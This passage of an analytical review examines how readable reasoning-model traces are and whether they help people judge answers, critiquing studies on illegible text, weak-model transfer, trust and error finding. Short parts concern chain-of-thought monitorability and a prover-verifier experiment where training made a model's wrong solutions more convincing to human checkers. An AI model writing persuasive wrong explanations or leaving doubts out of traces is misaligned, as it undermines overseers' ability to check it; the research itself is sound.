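A language rule also does little for clarity. A trace written entirely in English can still digress, repeat itself and return to settled questions, as R1's did in the ratings study. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* against treating traces as thoughts, are sceptical of efforts to make traces readable, remarking that making them "interpretable" has mostly meant putting them in pseudo-English. Sullivan and Koller doubt that language mixing is a real departure from human language, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence.

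### Passages that no reader can follow

Some traces are worse than untidy and contain passages that seem to make no sense. Sullivan and Koller quote a GPT-5 trace that came to light during testing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. GPT-5 wrote "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" between fragments about finishing some code.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) used a language model to search reasoning traces systematically for text without apparent meaning. According to Sullivan and Koller's account of the study, frontier reasoning models sometimes produced such text in the middle of otherwise valid traces. When Jose removed the illegible parts, the models performed considerably worse. Panfilov and colleagues (2026) extracted hidden reasoning from commercial models and also found text that people could not read.

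Sullivan and Koller take the removal result to mean that the strange text is useful to the model, and therefore legible to it. They may be right, but cutting passages also leaves gaps unlike anything the model normally continues from, so performance might suffer even if the missing passages held no information. Removing equally long legible passages from the same traces would show how much of the loss is due to the gaps.

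It is possible for models to use text that people can't read. Sullivan and Koller report that Zhu and colleagues (2026) prompted models to compress documents into such a form, and that the compressed text remained almost as useful for other purposes. It kept the information but dropped the grammar and full words that people need. An illegible passage in a trace might be a similar shorthand, or it might be a habit that training never removed.

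### Whether accuracy has to suffer

Sullivan and Koller prove that any cap on language drift also caps the reward a model can reach. They conclude that developers can't make traces easier to monitor without harming performance on the hardest new tasks.

The proof supports a weaker claim about readability. The researchers measure drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows when a model gives very low probability to text that people would plausibly write. This measure covers the answer as well as the trace, and people's answers include mistakes, so a model that makes far fewer mistakes can drift while its trace stays equally readable. Suppose people who write a certain trace go on to give the right answer 90% of the time. A model that writes exactly the same trace but answers wrongly 1% of the time has a drift of about 0.14. If it answers wrongly once in 10,000 times, its drift is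 about 0.60, and drift grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can produce the drift. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model with human-like traces would have to give correct answers after faulty reasoning, so the words in its traces would no longer mean what they mean to us. That may be true of some problems, but a model might also reason better than people do and still write clear prose, as a good textbook does. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested this theorem in an experiment.

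*Ring-Zero* is a partial counterexample, because it removed redundancy from traces without any visible loss of accuracy. After the first stage of training had produced long, repetitive traces, Tang and colleagues took the shortest correct attempt at each question and had the model delete the parts it judged redundant. They fine-tuned the original base model on these shortened traces and then continued with reinforcement learning, this time dividing each attempt's adjustments by its length. The score on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2% after the first stage to 88.1% after the fine-tuning and 92.5% after the reinforcement learning that followed. The fine-tuning also corrected numerical errors that had built up during training, so the gain can't be credited to shorter traces alone.

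The finished model divided its work under headings such as "Step 1:". On problems that it and four other models all solved, it used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as the others. Tang and colleagues describe the headings as spontaneous, but the pruning stage had already pushed the traces to be concise. They also say that human readers find the traces easier to follow, but their evidence is the preferences of a language model that compared traces in pairs.

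Their traces also worked well as training material. Qwen2.5-32B scored 78.4% after fine-tuning on 100,000 of them, against 72.6% after fine-tuning on 800,000 examples from R1. In the ratings study, by contrast, the least readable traces trained small models best. The two results may not conflict, because Tang and colleagues did not compare the readability of their traces with that of R1's, and they drew their traces from a much more accurate model than R1. The result does show that long, meandering traces are not always the best training material.

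### Whether the content of a trace matters

If a trace's content has no effect on the answer, it can be made readable without hurting accuracy, but people learn little from reading it. The maze experiments by Valmeekam and others suggest that the content may not matter. They trained models on examples that paired the right maze and solution with search steps from a different maze. Accuracy held up, though the swapped steps should have ruined training if the models had learned to solve mazes by carrying out the recorded search. Bhambri and colleagues got a similar result for some models after fine-tuning on deliberately wrong traces.

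Kambhampati and colleagues, from the same research group, conclude that intermediate text need not mean anything to a human reader. They speculate that it gives the model a scaffold for fitting its answer. They also dismiss the "aha" moments in R1's traces. They argue that a person says "aha" after a sudden change of mind, whereas a model that generates the word has no such hidden state, and the only difference at the next step is one more token in its context.

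This is a good argument against taking "aha" literally, but a weaker one about whole traces. A model computes each new token from the tokens before it, so hundreds of words of intermediate results can change the answer even if no single exclamation does. For example, an R1 trace that contains the correct sum is a different input from one that contains the wrong sum. Kambhampati and colleagues limit their objection to the idea that readers can interpret traces. They exempt research on how the text helps the model, such as work by Bogdan and colleagues on which steps an answer depends on.

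Researchers on the two sides have often tested different things. Swapping traces in the training data shows whether a model can learn a task without relevant traces. A model trained only on irrelevant ones can learn to ignore them and find the path directly. Cutting passages from a trace while the model is answering, as Jose did, tests whether a finished model relies on them. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for text that helps it, so a model like R1 may use its traces far more than a maze solver trained on shuffled ones. Sullivan and Koller found that their own models did use their traces to produce answers.

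*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) usefully distinguishes faithfulness from validity. A trace is valid if its steps form a sound line of reasoning, whether or not the model relied on them. The maze experiments suggest that a model can reach correct answers without valid traces. A model might depend heavily on a trace that contains errors, or write a valid one that had no influence on its answer. Tests that check only the final answer can't distinguish these cases.

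### Measuring legibility without readers

Human ratings are slow and expensive, and a developer who wants to track legibility during training would need scores for many thousands of traces. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, each based on a different definition of legibility.

One option is to have a language model grade the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons et al., 2025) defines legibility as whether a person can read and follow the trace, but uses a model to judge it. Jose's judge looked for meaningless passages, and the judge in *Ring-Zero* chose the more coherent of two traces. This method can catch mixed languages or a line like "Ear illusions." It may miss text that is hard for people but easy for a large model, which can process 10,000 tokens at once and does not get tired. It may also give a good grade to a trace that reads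 smoothly but is wrong.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, propose a different test, which measures how much a trace helps a weaker model. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark) and logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. They gave two small models progressively longer portions of each trace, starting with the first few per cent, and had them finish the problem each time. A trace's "transfer utility" is the average accuracy over all these portions. If a small model fails until it has seen half the trace and succeeds from then on, the score is about 0.5.

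GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked 11th on transfer utility. Its traces are fairly short and contain little repetition, but they seem to skip steps that a weaker model needs. Longer traces generally had higher transfer utility (a correlation of 0.68). Sizes and reasoning styles varied widely across the models. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens per trace, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716.

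Roytburg and colleagues overstate their finding when they conclude that the most capable models produce the least helpful traces. Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 tied for third on accuracy and ranked first and third on transfer utility. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but correlating the 12 models' ranks on overall accuracy and overall transfer utility gives only about −0.17, which is hard to distinguish from no relationship with so few models.

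R1's traces were among the most useful to small models, which helps to explain the ratings study. They were also among the longest of the 12 models' traces and ranked eighth for avoiding repetition, and length and repetition tire human readers. A small model may benefit when a trace spells out every comparison and repeats an intermediate result just before using it. If so, part of the gap between what people like and what models learn from exists because editing a trace for one removes things the other needs.

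Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether traces that help a weak model are easier for a weak model to check. They gave small models complete traces, some correct and some wrong, and asked them to judge whether each was correct. The table shows the results for mathematics problems that most of the reasoning models had failed. The last column is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of wrong traces the checker caught with the share of flagged traces that were actually wrong.

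| Model that wrote the traces | Accuracy on all tasks | Rank on transfer utility | F1 score of weak checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 0.470 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 0.630 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 0.846 |

When the researchers planted an error in GPT-OSS-120B's correct traces, the weak checkers did much better, scoring 0.832. They had more trouble detecting the model's own mistakes, perhaps because those occurred on harder problems.

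The pattern did not hold on every task. On the logic puzzles, traces with high transfer utility led to fewer false alarms but did not help the checkers catch more errors. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. Checking an answer in graduate chemistry requires facts that a small model may not know, and a clearly written trace doesn't help confirm them. People without training in the subject would face the same problem.

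Roytburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between transfer utility and the scores of three reward models, which developers use to grade responses in training. Training with such models would therefore not necessarily make traces more useful to a weaker reader. The researchers did not compare transfer utility with human judgments, and they note that legibility for people may be different.

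The third approach trains a model to write for a weaker checker. Kirchner and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), before the company had released a reasoning model. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a small model, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. The prover had to convince the verifier with correct solutions in some rounds and with wrong ones in others, and the verifier learned from the wrong ones. By this standard, solutions are legible if a weak checker can tell which are correct.

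Unlike the scores from judges and small models, this training was tested on people. Kirchner and colleagues had them check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people got better at judging the honest solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones, so the training made wrong explanations more persuasive as well as making honest ones clearer. The provers also solved fewer problems than a model rewarded only for correct answers.

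The texts in that experiment were short solutions to school problems, written to be checked, whereas a raw trace is a working text. Rewarding a model for convincing a checker could lead it to leave its doubts and failed attempts out of the trace. Whether developers should apply such a reward to raw traces therefore depends as much on oversight as on readability. A small verifier can also accept a proof that a person would find tedious, because repeated calculations don't hinder the verifier, just as they didn't hinder the small models that learned well from R1.

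## How traces change trust and the acceptance of right and wrong answers

The ratings that Bhambri and colleagues collected don't show whether a trace helps people decide which answers to believe. Palod and colleagues tested this by asking people to accept or reject R1's answers after they read its raw trace, read another text or received no explanation.

### The exam-problem study

The problems came from JEE-Bench, a set of Indian engineering entrance exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates on Prolific because they wanted readers who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem. People who can solve it don't need an explanation, so we learn little about the text from their judgments.

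The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the question and R1's answer. The others also saw R1's raw trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation in which DeepSeek V3 argued that the answer was correct, or a for-and-against explanation in which V3 wrote up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. On the integral that R1 solved correctly, the arguments against its answer included a warning that someone might misapply the symmetry rule and a remark that one sign error would lead to option B. V3 did not claim that R1 had made either mistake.

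Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random for each person. Half the answers were wrong, so accepting them all or rejecting them all would have earned only half the bonus for correct judgments. People therefore had a reason to look for differences between the answers.

Readers of raw traces accepted 75 of 100 right answers and 54 of 100 wrong ones. Their false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 54 of 129, or 41.9%. The published rates for the answer-only group fit 96 answers of each kind, as if one participant were missing. On that count, the group accepted 58 right answers and 52 wrong ones, so its false trust was 52 of 110, or 47.3%.

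| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| For-and-against explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

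In Palod and colleagues' study, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. Readers of raw traces accepted wrong answers at the same rate as people who saw no trace, but accepted about 15 more right answers per hundred. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone.

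In a footnote, the researchers explain that the answer-only group did little better than chance because participants had limited knowledge of the subjects. That is a good explanation, but the trace readers came from the same pool and had the same limits. If their better judgments were not luck, the traces gave them some useful information.

The researchers also describe the for-and-against explanation as the only text that led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did. But readers of summaries also did both, by smaller margins.

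### Sensitivity and bias

The trace readers' higher acceptance of right answers could reflect greater sensitivity, a stronger bias towards accepting, or both. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, gives each a number. Let H be the share of right answers a reader accepts and F the share of wrong ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

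d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity (d′) is zero for a reader who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Bias (c) is zero for a neutral reader and negative for one who tends to accept answers. A reader who accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones has a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.28.

For raw traces, d′ is z(0.75) − z(0.54) = 0.67 − 0.10 = 0.57. It is 0.16 with the answer alone and 0.54 with arguments for and against. All three are low. With a d′ of 0.57, a reader with no bias toward accepting or rejecting answers would judge about 61% of them correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

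By this measure, readers distinguished right from wrong answers about equally well with raw traces and with for-and-against explanations, but they accepted answers more readily with raw traces. If trace readers had kept the same ability to tell right from wrong but been only as inclined to accept answers as the answer-only group, they would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones. Those rates are almost exactly the ones for readers of the for-and-against explanations.

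This supports a weaker version of the researchers' warning. Raw traces seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but they also made people more willing to accept answers in general, which cancelled the protection against wrong answers. Which text is better therefore depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Someone checking a drug dose would probably prefer the for-and-against text, since accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, while someone choosing among many suggestions that are easy to try might prefer the raw trace.

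### How precise the rates are

Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so its standard error is about five points and its 95% interval extends roughly ten points on either side. The difference between two rates has a standard error of about seven points. The nearly identical rates of 54.0% and 54.2% are therefore compatible with raw traces raising or lowering the acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 14 points. The study found no sign of the harm its authors describe, but it does not show that traces are harmless.

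The apparent benefit is also uncertain. The difference in d′ between raw traces and the answer alone is 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.26. The true standard error is probably larger, because each person made eight judgments and many judgments concerned the same four problems. Combining the four groups that read some kind of text gives a slightly firmer comparison. These groups accepted 70.7% of right answers and 52.5% of wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% for the answer-only group.

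Palod and colleagues used regressions that account for differences between participants and between problems, but they compared every group only with the for-and-against group. They never directly tested raw traces against the answer alone, a comparison needed to support their main claim. In the regressions, the answer-only group judged answers less accurately than the for-and-against group (p = 0.032), and readers of one-sided explanations were more likely than that group to accept wrong answers (p = 0.017). The simple differences are less convincing, since the accuracy gap between the answer-only and for-and-against groups is 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

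Other research suggests that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others, which found that explanations on general-knowledge questions increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while providing sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. That study did not use raw traces.

False trust is also hard to compare across studies because it depends on how often the model is wrong. If a model were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in this study, false trust would be about 9.1% with the answer alone, 7.4% with raw traces and 7.1% with arguments for and against. These differences would seem small, even though readers would be just as good at catching errors as in the study. The figures are only illustrative, because people would probably accept more answers from a model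 they knew to be reliable.

### Readers who could solve the problem

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it given time, or could not solve the problem. Those who claimed to know it gave their own answer first.

Among people who said they could not solve the problem, readers of raw traces judged 58.9% of answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for the answer-only group. Among those who thought they might solve it, the figures were 61.7% and 47.4%. The order reversed among people who said they knew the solution, where raw-trace readers judged 63.6% correctly and the answer-only group 80.0%. People who already have a solution can compare it with the model's answer, and reading several hundred words of plausible mathematics might make them doubt a correct solution.

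The groups of people who knew the solution are too small to settle this. The accuracy figures for the one-sided and for-and-against explanations, 76.9% and 61.5%, match 10/13 and 8/13, so each may rest on as few as 13 judgments. Participants also chose their own category, and people who overrate their knowledge may read traces differently from others.

### When readers find a trace helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of for-and-against explanations, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of raw traces.

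If readers were reporting real insight into the model, we would expect the reverse order. V3 wrote the one-sided explanations without access to R1's trace, so they could not be based on how R1 actually reached its answer. The raw trace was the only one of the four texts that R1 generated while working on the problem, and readers found it the least helpful. Their judgments probably reflect how easily they could follow an argument for the answer.

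Readers who found a raw trace helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. Those who found it unhelpful accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts behind them:

| Reader's view of the raw trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful (113 judgments) | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
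| Unhelpful (87 judgments) | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When readers found the trace helpful, they caught 8 of the 51 wrong answers. When they did not, they caught 38 of 49 but also rejected nearly half the right ones. Sensitivity was about 0.20 when readers found the trace helpful and 0.82 when they did not.

Palod and colleagues infer that readers get worse at detecting wrong answers as an explanation becomes more convincing. But participants rated the reasoning after they judged the answer, and someone who has just decided that an answer is wrong is unlikely to credit the reasoning behind it, so the judgments may have shaped the ratings. The difference in accuracy, about 11 points, is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The pattern also reversed for the texts that V3 generated. Readers who found one-sided explanations helpful judged 59.6% of answers correctly, compared with 50.0% for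 those who did not. With for-and-against explanations, the figures were 64.0% and 50.9%.

Readers found 62 of the 100 traces with right answers helpful, and 51 of the 100 with wrong answers, so whether a reader finds a trace helpful is a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

### Summaries that raise trust without raising scores

People can also talk with a model while they solve a problem, rather than only accept or reject its finished answer. Fernandes and colleagues had 559 people solve ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the US law school admission test, with an AI chat beside the questions. Participants had to send at least one message per problem and could send as many more as they liked before choosing their own answer. A participant who copied every answer from either of the two models in the study would have scored five.

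| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, answer behind a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

The cleanest comparison is between the answer-only and summary groups, since both used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points on the five-point scale, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.011). The two groups solved almost the same number of problems, and the data rule out a gain of more than about a quarter of a problem from summaries. Before the study, the researchers predicted that any kind of trace would improve scores.

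The summaries may not have caused all of the increase in trust. After every problem, people in both trace groups also answered questions about the reasoning, including how useful it was, while the answer-only group did not. Answering these questions ten times might draw attention to the reasoning and make the system seem more thorough.

The full-trace group solved 0.72 fewer problems than the answer-only group, but it is unclear whether the traces caused this because the full-trace group also used a different model. In addition, they saw the trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer, which the researchers intended to encourage independent thinking. Participants who did not press it had to infer the model's answer from a long text. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge both problems and limit their claim about full traces to open models that display long reasoning.

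All three groups overestimated their scores, by 1.74 problems with answers only, 1.96 with summaries and 2.44 with full traces. Estimates hardly differed between the groups, so the larger error with full traces came from lower scores. The researchers had promised a 40 pence bonus for an accurate estimate, so participants had a reason to be realistic.

Traces also did little to help people recognise which of their own answers were right. After each problem, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They were about 6.5 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones when they saw the answer alone, 6.2 points with summaries and 4.7 with full traces, differences small enough to be chance. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone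 who always reports 50 scores 0.25. All three groups did worse than that, scoring 0.289 with the answer alone, 0.296 with summaries and 0.342 with full traces.

Workload barely differed between groups, whereas Bhambri and colleagues' participants gave R1's traces near-maximum workload ratings. People solving problems with a chat can skim a trace or ignore it. In the full-trace group, 35% said they relied on the model for answers with little checking, and 21% said they worked out their own answer and then compared it with the model's reasoning. Another 10% found the traces a burden. One of them asked the model to "dumb it down", in effect asking for the summary that another group received automatically.

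The researchers also examined why people with traces overrated themselves. People who found the interaction more interesting and exciting overestimated their scores more, even after allowing for how much they trusted the AI. Participants rated their interest and excitement after finishing the problems, so these ratings may reflect satisfaction with how they thought they had done.

### Expressions of certainty

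A trace can also affect trust through its tone. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people short factual questions with a model's answer and a step-by-step rationale. Each person saw three sound rationales and three flawed ones. Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing confidence, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", some ended with one expressing doubt, and the rest had neither.

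| Rationale | Answers accepted | Trust in the information (1 to 5) | Confidence in the decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| Flawed | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |
| Ends with certainty | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| No comment | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Ends with doubt | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |

The tone of the last sentence changed acceptance by 12 points, while a flaw in the reasoning changed it by 8. Each closing sentence appeared equally often with sound and flawed rationales, so it contained no information about the reasoning or the answer. In signal detection terms, the closing sentences changed people's bias but could not have improved their sensitivity.

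The study is weaker evidence about accepting wrong answers than its design suggests. In the example Sun and colleagues print, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed rationale first places Miami in California, then puts it on the Atlantic, and ends with the correct answer, no. If the other questions followed this pattern, every answer was right and the extra rejections after a flawed rationale were mistakes. People who know where Miami is have good reason to accept the answer and ignore the rationale, which may be why people accepted 86% of answers after a flawed rationale.

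Participants nevertheless described noticing conflicts between the reasoning and the answer. One wrote that the answer seemed right but the reasoning pointed to a different one, which "made me more wary". Several asked for explicit statements of uncertainty to help them decide how much to trust the AI, although the ones they had just seen were arbitrary.

The researchers also varied whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay or only when the reader pressed a button. This made no significant difference. With about 23 people in each group and acceptance close to 90% throughout, the study could have detected only a large effect.

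### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

Trust ratings and overall accuracy can both be high even when a text doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer will judge 90% of them correctly. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of "error verifiability", the degree to which a justification lets a reader determine whether an answer is correct. They define justification as the reasoning a user can see, which excludes hidden traces, so their results apply to displayed explanations and worked solutions but not necessarily to raw traces.

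A rater first judges each answer without its justification. This divides the answers into four groups: wrong answers the rater accepted, wrong answers the rater rejected, right answers the rater rejected and right answers the rater accepted. A rater then judges the answers again with the justification. The score, v_bal, is the average share of correct judgments across the four groups:

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

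The subscripts stand for false positives, true negatives, false negatives and true positives. Because each group counts equally, a rater who accepts everything scores 0.5 however accurate the model is. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, raters who read DeepSeek V3's justifications correctly judged 7.3% of false positives, 26.3% of true negatives, 95.0% of false negatives and 99.1% of true positives. The average is 0.569, only slightly better than accepting everything.

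Most of the raters were language models. To check whether the models could stand in for people, Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight with one. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference of four judgments out of 152, which is too small to show that the justifications had an effect. These students had passed a mathematics test and could judge most answers without help, much like the participants in Palod and colleagues' study who already knew the solution.

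Three small commercial models judged the same 40 answers. Their agreement with the students was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate agreement, although Zhu and colleagues call it high. They reached it by letting the models reason briefly when judging answers alone, but not when judging answers with justifications. They did not test agreement on factual questions, which make up three of their five benchmarks.

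### Better models and more convincing mistakes

Zhu and colleagues conclude that neither further training nor greater capability makes justifications better at exposing errors. They tested two open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, in their initial versions, after fine-tuning on examples, and then after preference optimisation, which trains a model towards responses that judges preferred. After fine-tuning, raters who had first accepted a wrong GSM8K answer from Tulu changed their minds 71.7% of the time when they read the justification. After preference optimisation, this fell to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all responses more fluent and so removed clues to errors.

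Their broader claim that verifiability stays flat or declines during training doesn't match their tables. Between the initial and final versions, v_bal rose by 0.05 to 0.13 for both models on all four benchmarks in this test. Most of the gain came from raters recognising right answers more often. In all eight cases, raters got slightly worse at confirming that an answer they had already rejected was wrong. A reader worried about errors would care more about this decline than about the rising average.

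Stronger models generally had lower v_bal, and most of the loss came from wrong answers. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3 answered 98% correctly but had a v_bal of 0.516, and raters caught none of the wrong answers they had accepted at first. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception. It answered 90.3% correctly and had the highest v_bal on that benchmark, 0.833.

A very accurate model also makes few mistakes to study. With 200 questions per benchmark, a model that is right 98% of the time gets about four wrong, yet those four determine half of its v_bal. These questions are likely to be unusually hard or to have a faulty reference answer, so raters might misjudge the model's answers however clear the justifications are. To isolate the effect of the writing, researchers would have to compare justifications from strong and weak models for the same wrong answers.

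### Rewriting justifications to reveal doubt

A justification's style affects trust, but a more readable style does not necessarily make errors easier to see, at least for model raters. Zhu and colleagues tried three rewrites that kept the content and the answer. One divided the text into numbered steps, another made it more formal and precise, and the third removed repetition. These changes are similar to those that make a raw trace easier to read. All three lowered v_bal on GSM8K for every model tested, by up to 0.08. On MATH500 the effects were small and went in both directions.

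They also rewrote the justifications with the lowest model confidence to sound uncertain. If the models' confidence tracked their errors, v_bal would be highest when only some of the justifications sounded uncertain. In most cases it was highest when they rewrote either all or none, and the improvement was usually below 0.02. Hedging changed the tone without identifying the errors, much like the arbitrary sentences of doubt in Sun and colleagues' study.

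Two other methods worked better because they added information. In "reflect-and-rephrase", a model compares a response with several alternative responses to the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the justification to point out the doubtful steps. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 for all three models on the two mathematics benchmarks. It was unreliable on factual questions, lowering the score for two of the three models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Comparing attempts often reveals a wrong calculation, but it may miss a false claim that the model repeats every time.

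For factual questions, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check each claim and added visible notes to those it judged wrong or could not verify. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086 on the two benchmarks where they report using the method. Raters who read these notes are partly following Claude's verdicts, so the improvement depends on how reliable Claude is. If Claude marked a true claim as false, its note could lead a reader to reject a right answer.

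## Whether traces help people find mistakes

A person can reject a wrong answer without knowing what is wrong with it. Finding the mistake is a stricter test because the reader has to identify the faulty step. It is also closer to what teachers and programmers need, since they usually want to correct the reasoning as well as reject the answer.

Researchers can measure how well people find mistakes only if they know where the mistakes are. Models' own errors are hard to catalogue, and two versions of a solution rarely have errors in the same place. Most studies therefore take short, correct solutions and insert an error.

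### Planting one error in six layouts

Lim and colleagues compared six layouts. One was a direct answer, and another was plain step-by-step text. A majority-vote layout showed readers how well the answers from five GPT-5 attempts agreed. The other three added structure. One laid out a plan and then carried it out, one solved a series of subproblems in turn, and one gave a general recipe and then applied it to the problem.

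The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 solved in every layout, so that readers would compare presentation rather than accuracy. Of 140 candidates, 27 qualified, nine each from school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles. They used nine of these for the error task, three from each subject.

For the six arithmetic and logic problems, the researchers planted an error in all six layouts. For the three factual problems, they did so only in the subproblem and recipe layouts, where they could change a fact without changing the source passages. This produced 42 traces with errors, and the researchers checked by hand that each contained exactly one.

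The readers were 50 students from courses taught by the principal investigator. Each student worked on three problems from one subject and saw every problem in all six layouts, in random order. On the first problem, they identified where the reasoning changed direction, which step led most directly to the answer and which step introduced an important supporting fact. On the second, they looked for the planted error and could answer "I cannot determine". Students who picked a step also named the type of error and said whether it affected the answer. On the third, they rated how far they would rely on the reasoning, whether they would verify it first and how easy it was to understand.

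### Noticing an error and locating it

| Layout | Errors noticed | False alarms on clean traces | Right step, among readers who named one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 |
| Step by step | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
| Majority vote | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan, then execution | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
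| Recipe | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

Readers noticed between 92% and 96% of the errors in every layout, including the direct answers, which had the least reasoning to check. They noticed errors far better than readers in Palod and colleagues' exam study rejected wrong answers. This is probably due in part to the design, in which each student saw the same problem six times, sometimes with an error and sometimes without. Anyone who had read a clean version already knew the right answer and could spot a trace that reached a different one. In 148 of the 153 cases where readers named a step, they believed that the error affected the answer. The scoring was also lenient, because "I cannot determine" counted as noticing an error.

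The layouts differed much more in whether readers could find the faulty step. Readers who named a step were right 95% of the time with step-by-step text, 90% with subproblems and 57% with a plan followed by its execution. If the step-by-step and plan layouts were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But that calculation treats the judgments as independent, and the judgments for each of these two layouts came from only six altered traces, so one awkwardly placed error could account for much of the difference.

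The subproblem layout did nearly as well as plain text, so structure alone doesn't explain the pattern. The plan and recipe layouts both describe a method and then carry it out, so a wrong premise in the first part can reappear in the second. A reader who picks the later appearance has noticed the mistake but gets no credit for locating it. Lim and colleagues did not test whether this explains the pattern.

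Subproblems led to slightly more false alarms than plans, and each led to only three more than step-by-step text. The false-alarm rates also cover different mixes of subjects. Students who worked on factual questions never saw an error in four of the layouts, so the clean traces in those layouts came largely from factual questions. The clean traces in the subproblem and recipe layouts included more arithmetic and logic.

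If these rates held elsewhere and one trace in ten contained an error, a person checking 100 traces as step-by-step text would flag about 16, of which seven would be sound. With plans, the person would flag about 27, of which 17 would be sound. Checking plans would catch nearly the same number of errors but take much more time on sound traces.

### What readers preferred and what they would verify

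The plan layout received 13 of the students' 50 preference votes, and step-by-step text and subproblems received 11 each. A two-vote lead is too small to show a preference for plans over plain text. But the three layouts with added structure received 31 votes between them, which is better evidence that many readers liked some kind of structure.

Sixteen students said the step-by-step text layout made wrong steps easiest to detect, while nine chose subproblems. But 13 said subproblems made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, while ten chose step-by-step text. These opinions roughly match the students' performance.

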